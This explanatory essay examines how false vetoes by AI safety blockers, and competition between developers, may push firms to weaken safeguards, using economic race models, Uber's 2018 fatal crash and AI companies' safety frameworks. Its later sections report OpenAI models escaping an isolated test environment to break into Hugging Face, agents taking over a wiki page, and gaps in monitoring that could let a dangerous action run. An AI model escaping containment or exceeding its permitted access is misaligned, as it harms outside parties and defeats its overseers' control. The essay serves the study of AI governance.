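Switching models isn't always possible either. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which the model operates a computer, Anthropic gave a score of zero to any task where the safeguards intervened.

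The weaker fallback model must also be safe enough to receive the dangerous requests along with the harmless ones. By August, the fallback for biology was the newer Opus 5. With a better fallback, users lose less from a false veto, but if the fallback can also help an attacker, a veto no longer prevents the harm.

### Narrower categories and verified access

Developers can remove false vetoes quickly by narrowing the blocked category. If they only drop whole topics, they do not need a more accurate classifier, but they have to accept any harm from those topics. Searching for vulnerabilities helps defenders fix their software, but it is also the first step of many attacks, and Anthropic's September rule relies on blocking the later steps.

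The range of questions a classifier should block also changes as models improve, and a range that suits one model may be too narrow for the next. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic says it widened the category for Fable 5 because it was no longer certain that the narrow selection was enough. It says part of the reason was that the model could do more real scientific work.

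Verifying who is asking can remove false vetoes that no improvement in the classifier could, because it adds information that the request doesn't contain. Anthropic runs one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, in which approved organizations use Mythos with looser safeguards in their own field. The other safeguards still apply to participants in the life-sciences program, so a biologist doesn't gain access to hacking tools.

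But approval takes time, and the first programs were small. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organizations, and scientists were still waiting for general enrollment in the life-sciences program. By November, organizations could apply through expanded versions of both programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A student or a small foreign hospital may still find it hard to qualify. The developer also relies more on its vetting, because a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account would face fewer checks than an ordinary user.

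## Why competition might erode a blocker, and why it might not

Reducing false vetoes takes money and time, and a developer can avoid both by loosening the blocker or removing it. The argument that competition will push developers to do this has four steps:

1. False vetoes are frequent and customers notice them.
2. Nobody sees a prevented catastrophe. A system with a 1% chance of causing one each year still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without any. A blocker that cut the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise that to 99%, so the firm's record will probably look the same either way.
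3. A rival without a blocker can offer a product that does more.
4. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who are neither the firm's customers nor its owners, so the firm has little financial reason to count it.

If all four hold, a firm can lose money by keeping a blocker that the public would want it to keep.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system act as people intend the alignment tax, or safety tax. According to a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Paul Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with it: getting developers to pay it and reducing it.

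Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the time of ChatGPT's launch:

- **Performance tax:** the safer system does some tasks worse.
- **Development tax:** making the system safer takes staff, computing power and human feedback.
- **Time-to-deployment tax:** the safer system takes longer to release.

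False vetoes are a performance tax, which Leike suggests measuring by the extra computing power a safer system needs to match a less safe one. Redwood's story filter vetoed about a quarter of harmless drafts. If each new draft had the same chance of being vetoed, getting a harmless sentence past the filter took 1.33 drafts on average, a tax of about 33%. The measure doesn't work when a blocker vetoes the same action every time, because the warehouse robot could retry its best safe route any number of times and still be blocked.

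Developers can accept more false vetoes in order to release a model sooner. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 by tuning its classifiers conservatively.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch models. He also pointed out that some of the pressure doesn't depend on rivals, since a less capable model is worth less to customers and each day of delay loses sales.

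### A break-even example

Suppose a firm has a yearly revenue of R. A blocker costs it 15% of that through false vetoes, and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. If a catastrophe would cost the firm L, the blocker saves it 0.009 × L a year on average. The firm gains by keeping the blocker only if

0.009 × L > 0.15R, which means L > 16.7R.

Now suppose the firm would go bankrupt after losing 10R. The blocker then saves it at most 0.09R a year, which is less than the blocker costs, so the firm drops it, however large the public harm. If a catastrophe did 1,000R of damage, the blocker would prevent an average of 9R a year, 60 times what it costs the firm.

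If false vetoes cost half as much, the firm leaves the blocker on instead of turning it off. The blocker then costs 7.5% of revenue, and the break-even loss falls to 8.3R. A more accurate blocker can therefore make the public safer because the firm is willing to use it, even if it stops no more catastrophes than the old one would if left on.

The cap matters a lot in this example, and it varies between firms. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would almost certainly survive it. Most startups probably wouldn't, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic survived would depend on whether investors put in more money. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could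 cover, but a catastrophe could do far more damage.

The owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits, which can raise the cap. By Trout's figures, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, about 23 times the revenue it expected that year. Owners with 23R to lose should keep the blocker in the example even if they care only about their own losses.

But a young firm may worry more about running out of money. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which firms take too little care when poor sales threaten them more than accidents do. In the example, if losing 15% of its revenue raised the firm's yearly chance of bankruptcy by one percentage point, the firm would be slightly more likely to fail with the blocker than without it.

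The firm also has to guess the risk. If it thinks the blocker removes 90% of the risk, lowering its estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% doubles the break-even loss to 33R. Trout lists overconfident founders among the industry's problems.

### Race models

The example treats the 15% as fixed, but what a firm loses by being careful depends on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins.

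The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its caution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which loses it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

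s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each expects to win less often, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
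| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing about capabilities makes this race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. But adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than caution, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

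The result about knowledge also depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a two-state version of the model. They found that, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, publishing both sides' capabilities is safer than keeping them private, because rivals who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less.

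Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of caution lowers a team's score by one unit. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let this trade-off vary. Firms in their model divide computing power between safety and performance, and a parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If θ is 1.5, a firm that doubles both amounts lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. If θ is below 1, doubling both raises those odds. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be negative for products such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

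### When firms spend the safety gain

These models also complicate the hopeful result in the break-even example, where cheaper vetoes led the firm to keep its blocker. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a safety breakthrough can leave the world no safer, because firms respond by building more capable and riskier systems. Economists call this risk compensation, as when some drivers speed up when they wear seatbelts.

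In the example, the blocker removes 90% of the risk. If the firm relies on it to release a model with ten times the underlying risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe returns to 1%. Risk compensation stops when firms are so close to the limit of what they can build that further performance is too expensive, and cheaper safety then reduces risk.

A firm's incentive to cut corners on safety also depends on its position in the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state far behind has little reason to take risks, but a capable state slightly behind a bitter rival will cut corners to catch up.

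Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

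Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their rival had, and there was weaker evidence that they also chose it more often when behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the patterns need a new test. If they hold up, they cast doubt on the break-even example's assumption that firms respond to the size of the risk.

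### Forces that favour keeping the blocker

Several forces push the other way, and each changes one term in the example. The last column assumes the original 15% cost and a cap of 10R.

| Force | What it changes | When it is enough to save the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay more for reliability | Lowers the net cost | The extra payments exceed 6% of revenue |
| The blocker prevents losses customers would bear | Lowers the net cost | Customers value this at more than 6% of revenue, and pay for it |
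| A rule binds all rivals | Lowers the cost, because fewer customers can leave | Departing customers account for more than 6 of the 15 points |
| Liability | Raises the firm's loss, L | Never, because L can't exceed 10R |
| Reputation | Raises L through lost future sales | Only if future profits raise the cap above 16.7R |
| Compulsory insurance | Turns L into a yearly premium | The cover exceeds 16.7R |

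Customers often want safer products. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, over ordinary models of similar size, so its performance tax was negative for them. Customers could likewise prefer an agent with a blocker that stops it from deleting their files.

Competition can even lead firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which companies build competing products on one provider's language model and pay for its accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Each company generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents lower its costs and help it take sales from rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

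Tsoy's model covers only minor errors, and this limits the argument from customer demand. Customers will pay for vetoes that protect them but have less reason to pay for ones that protect strangers. A firm could keep the part of its blocker that prevents lost files and remove the part that prevents catastrophes. Trout similarly argues that market forces do much to prevent accidents that hurt customers, but that liability is needed more when the victims are outsiders. Even when customers are the ones at risk, they can reward safety only if they can tell which product is safer.

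### Liability, insurance and reputation

In the example, liability makes no difference beyond 10R. It works best against harms the firm could pay for and survive. If owners expect the government to rescue the firm, their loss is even smaller.

Compulsory insurance can avoid the cap, because the firm pays for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. If an insurer charged exactly the expected loss and could tell whether the blocker worked, a firm with cover of K would save 0.009 × K a year by keeping it. If K is limited to the $20 billion that Trout thinks insurers could cover, the saving exceeds 15% of revenue only for firms with revenue below about $1.2 billion. Insurance could therefore make the blocker worth keeping for a startup, but not for one of the largest developers.

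Besides setting a price, an insurer can refuse cover to a firm without a blocker or pay for safety research. Trout favours a compulsory scheme with a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks. He works for an AI insurance company, but he concedes that the market won't produce such a scheme by itself. Existing policies exclude many of the relevant harms, including failures of critical infrastructure.

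Reputation has a similar weakness to liability. A disaster at one developer could damage trust in all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in the nuclear industry. Each firm therefore has a strong interest in its rivals' caution but bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

### Restraint out of self-interest

Firms may also hold back because a catastrophe would ruin them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

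If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome within the main class of strategies studied is restraint, in which the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. This result is the best theoretical reason to expect caution without regulation, because it doesn't require the firms to care about the public.

However, the risk of disaster may have to be very high for restraint to benefit the two firms jointly. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and by 10% if both kept pace with safety. Under the model's assumptions, racing would have to carry a constant risk of at least 10% a year, ten times the risk in the break-even example.

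Restraint also depends on firms knowing what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk would each stop if the other did, but when they can't observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

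*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe harms a firm equally whether the firm or its rival causes it, so the danger gives the firm no reason to let the rival go first. The disagreement is mainly about whether one firm's restraint makes the world safer. It does if the rival also slows down and researchers use the extra time to work on safety, but not if the rival takes the lead.

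Firms face less competitive pressure to weaken a blocker on systems they don't sell. Leike argued that AI used for safety research could bear a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times, because it doesn't compete for customers. The pressure is stronger for agents that help build a firm's next product, because false vetoes slow the firm down relative to its competitors.

### Rules that bind every rival

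*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that when all firms cut back on safety together, they end up in much the same relative positions. A rule that requires every firm to keep a blocker could therefore cost each firm much less than being the only one to keep it. Suppose 10 of the 15 points in the example come from customers who leave for a rival, and 5 from vetoes that make the product less useful to everyone. If no rival may drop its blocker, the cost falls to 5% of revenue and the break-even loss falls to 5.6R, well below the cap.

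*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could achieve when firms choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In its model, three competing firms get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. When only one firm slows down, its rivals only partly follow, and the risk falls much less. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the figures themselves.

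Gan also separates two causes of the race, the contest for commercial leadership and each firm's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk, but the contest's share falls to 65% when averaged over both orders of removal. The calculation leaves out harm to the public, so it can't show how much difference full liability would make.

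A safety rule that covers the wrong thing may leave much of the risk in place. In Gan's model, requiring every firm to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without limiting research speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. A law that required blockers but let firms set their own veto thresholds would have a similar gap, because a firm could comply with a blocker that vetoes almost nothing. Tsoy's model suggests that too strict a rule could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. A national rule would also leave foreign rivals free to compete without a blocker, and Jensen and colleagues note that this gives governments a reason to regulate too little.

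## What developers have done when safeguards proved costly

If competition erodes blockers, some developers should have weakened a safeguard because its false vetoes put them behind a rival. Establishing such a case requires knowing what the developer changed, what reason it gave and what part its rivals played. Companies seldom publish all of this. The best-documented example of a weakened safeguard comes from the investigation of a fatal crash.

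### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

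The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

For the next second, the car held back its emergency braking. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, so that the software could check the hazard and the human operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist.

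After the delay, a second rule let the car brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then braking couldn't prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Emergency braking acts as a blocker because it overrides the driving software when a crash is imminent. Uber's delay resembles the slower second stage in Claude Code's auto mode, which rechecks flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones. But delay is more dangerous in a car, which travels about 19 metres in a second at 43 mph, than for a command to delete files, which can wait for a second check.

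Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended Uber's car. Rear-end crashes have many causes, but sudden braking makes them more likely. The second rule is harder to defend, because once the software had spent a second confirming the hazard, a false alarm was less likely and braking could still have made the crash less severe.

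A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph if it had braked at Uber's maximum permitted force as soon as it recognised the emergency. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been between 30 and 35 mph. The delay was only one of several settings that favoured a smooth ride over a hard stop, and removing it alone might not have saved her.

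### The safeguard Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking system was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Early coverage could give the impression that Uber had disabled this system to avoid false alarms. Citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and that Uber had disabled Volvo's system in that mode.

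The final report gives a different reason for disabling the Volvo system. Uber and Volvo told investigators that it was incompatible with Uber's own system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both issued them.

Volvo simulated its braking system's response to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These figures are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in a good result.

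After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving. The incompatibility, though real, could therefore be solved, and Uber had chosen to test on public roads before solving it.

Uber replaced both safeguards with the operator. Video showed her looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had completed the route 73 times before in self-driving mode. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", including the company's failure to guard against the complacency that sets in when people supervise a machine that usually works. In effect, Uber reduced unnecessary interventions by an automatic safeguard by relying on a person who was likely to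 miss real hazards.

Uber's case is good evidence that false vetoes lead developers to weaken a blocker, but much weaker evidence about the role of competition. Neither of Uber's stated reasons involves a rival, and a company with no competitors would also want its test cars to stop braking for imaginary hazards. Competition may still have added pressure, since several companies were trying to build self-driving cars and a car that kept braking for nothing would have looked bad beside theirs.

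### A braking rule for every carmaker

The US government later tried to make a similar safeguard compulsory. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule that requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, in daylight or darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

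NHTSA's automatic braking rule also tests for needless braking. The car drives over a steel plate in the road in one test and between two parked cars in the other, and the system must not add more than a quarter of a g of braking in either. This prevents a system from passing the rule's other tests by braking for everything. But two staged tests can't show how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary traffic, where a driver might meet thousands of harmless objects in a week.

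The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In its Federal Register reply (2024), the agency corrected an error in one pedestrian test, clarified the requirements for warning signals and denied most of the other requests. The group's president called the decision disastrous and said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. In January 2025, the group asked a federal court to review the rule.

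The rule applies to every manufacturer, so a carmaker that complies can't lose customers to a rival that leaves the system out. Fear of being undercut therefore doesn't explain much of the opposition, though some firms may find compliance harder than others, which would leave a smaller competitive motive. In the terms of the earlier break-even example, the carmakers were objecting mainly to the part of the cost that remains when all rivals bear it. Even when a common rule stops firms from undercutting each other by dropping a safeguard, the industry still has an incentive to lobby against the rule.

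The lobbying may have had some effect. The Trump administration froze pending regulations three days after the group went to court, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the Department of Transportation was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years to meet the hardest parts of the standard. The 2029 deadline stands unless the government adopts that change.

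NHTSA also delayed a softer measure, a plan to add pedestrian braking and other features to the five-star safety ratings that help buyers compare cars. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA postponed the change until the 2027 model year after a carmakers' group complained that the agency hadn't published procedures for the pedestrian tests. The stated reason was administrative, but the delay left buyers less able to tell which cars are safer.

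### Permission to respond to a careless rival

AI companies have written the possibility of competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version published in April 2025, sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a dangerous level of ability. It also lets OpenAI lower those requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it

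- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

According to the framework, the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new version objected to the clause.

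The case for the clause is strongest when the danger comes from attackers. If someone who wants to build a weapon can get the same help from an unprotected rival model, OpenAI's classifier prevents little harm, while its false vetoes do as much damage as before. In the expected-cost rule, this lowers C, the harm that a veto prevents, and so raises the best veto threshold.

The argument fails when the danger comes from the agent itself, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's agents any less dangerous. Suppose a rival's agents have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and OpenAI's would have the same chance without a blocker. If the risks are independent, removing OpenAI's blocker raises the total from 1% to almost 2%. The first condition should rule out an adjustment here, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

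The third condition offers limited protection because it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the careless rival. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective.

When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework's competitor clause requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment, but the framework doesn't repeat that requirement for these judgments. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary decision about a new model without OpenAI formally lowering its standards.

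The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic has gone furthest in acting on this reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready. From 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower those requirements if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 revision replaced the commitment to hold back models and separated measures that Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections,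 the world could end up less safe.

This is the clearest case here of a developer citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. However, the commitment covered when to stop developing or releasing models, not how strict any blocker should be. A few months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models, accepting more false vetoes in exchange. So a company can abandon a promise to stop unilaterally and still tighten its blockers. The two may even be connected, since a strict blocker can allow a company to release a model it otherwise couldn't.

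### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during internal security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers to all its internal tests. These tests ran without its safety classifiers or the system that reviews agents' actions.

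OpenAI says the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The *Preparedness Framework* likewise calls for testing models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, because a model that refuses looks less capable than it is. Even a correct refusal therefore interferes with the measurement. This is a good reason to turn off refusals inside the test environment, but it doesn't explain why nothing stopped the agents once they had left it. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on the tests either. It later estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

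That August, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered another explanation, remarking that false positives had shaped OpenAI's choices. He was replying to Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring AI agents at OpenAI, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Irving's explanation is plausible, since an agent that is supposed to attack software in a test will set off alarms designed to catch attacks. But OpenAI's published accounts don't give false positives as the reason for the missing safeguards, and a brief remark is weak evidence of a company's motives. Even if Irving was right, his remark wouldn't show whether competition also influenced the decision.

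OpenAI then tightened its safeguards at considerable expense. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, with classifiers that now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

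OpenAI's rule for serious alerts errs towards false vetoes. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. But the activity can continue while they investigate, and OpenAI's target for issuing the alert is another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore have up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. Like Uber's one-second delay, this interval reduces false vetoes but gives a dangerous action more time.

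OpenAI adopted its new safety monitoring when a rival could use the time to get ahead, which simple competitive pressure would not predict. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, said it didn't need to slow down, and that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring. On the work it monitors, OpenAI accepted twice the performance tax that Jan Leike had thought might be prohibitive, although much of that work is internal and the share of its total computing budget must be smaller.

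Several things made the slowdown easier. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in, and it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A model that doesn't follow instructions is a worse product as well as more dangerous, so part of the delay may have served OpenAI's commercial interests.

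The episode shows that a leading developer will make large sacrifices for a few weeks after a serious warning, but not whether it would keep making them for years without another incident while rivals sacrificed less.

### Laws that limit loosening

Governments can directly push developers towards stricter blockers. In June 2026, for example, US export controls on Fable 5 led Anthropic to add a stricter classifier. That order targeted one company and followed a single discovery, whereas California and the European Union have passed general laws that rely mainly on disclosure.

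OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and as a public summary for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It covers risks such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable.

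These laws make some kinds of loosening harder to hide. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore have to publicly justify a new competitor clause. But OpenAI's framework describes safeguards such as classifiers and human review in general terms, without error rates or veto thresholds. A company with such a framework could make a classifier much more permissive without changing the text.

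OpenAI has asked California to go further, with amendments that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, as OpenAI had begun to do more widely itself. If the state agreed, rivals would have to take on a burden that OpenAI already carries. The request fits the theory that firms prefer safeguards that bind everyone. It would make equal sense for a company worried about catastrophe or one worried about its market share, so we can't infer from it which motive matters more.

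Companies could also agree to limit what they all build, for example by promising not to build AI above a certain level of ability until they had adequate safeguards for it. Each firm would need a way to check that the others were complying. If a developer could appear to stay under the limit while building a stronger model, careful firms would fall behind and the agreement probably wouldn't last. An agreement about blockers would likewise need a way to check each firm's miss rate.

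### How far the cases support the argument

The table separates the reasons that developers gave from the role of competition.

| Case | What changed | Stated reason | Role of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's braking delay | Weaker safeguard | False alarms | Inferred |
| Uber's use of Volvo's system | Safeguard off while Uber's software drove | Technical incompatibility | Inferred |
| US braking rule | Carmakers opposed it; government plans a partial delay | Cost, annoyed drivers, technical difficulty | Small, because the rule binds all carmakers |
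| OpenAI's competitor clause | Permission to weaken safeguards, with conditions | A rival's release changes the overall risk | Stated, but hypothetical |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Weaker commitment to stop alone | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe | Stated |
| OpenAI's slowdown | Stronger safeguards | A break-in and signs of dangerous abilities | Did not prevent the change |

False vetoes can lead a developer to weaken a blocker, as they did at Uber, and competition influences what AI companies are willing to promise. But none of these cases shows a developer loosening a working blocker because a rival's product had fewer false vetoes. Anthropic's reductions in Fable 5's vetoes come closest, since customers had complained and could have gone elsewhere, but Anthropic's published figures can't show how much of the reduction came from accepting more misses.

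The absence of a clear case is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders would rarely find out. A developer may be able to raise the veto threshold by changing a single number on its servers. Users would notice fewer false vetoes and welcome the change. An outside tester would need to send roughly 2,300 dangerous requests before the change and as many after it to detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2%. The developer would probably close the tester's account long before then.

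Even dramatic failures can stay hidden for a while. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. The following week, OpenAI revealed six more incidents under a new system for reporting its models' misbehaviour, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The system is voluntary and covers what models do, not how strictly the company blocks them.

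The owner of a wiki page or a hacked company may notice and complain, but a loosened blocker harms no one until it misses something. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, and the public learned of the one-second delay only after a death and a federal investigation.
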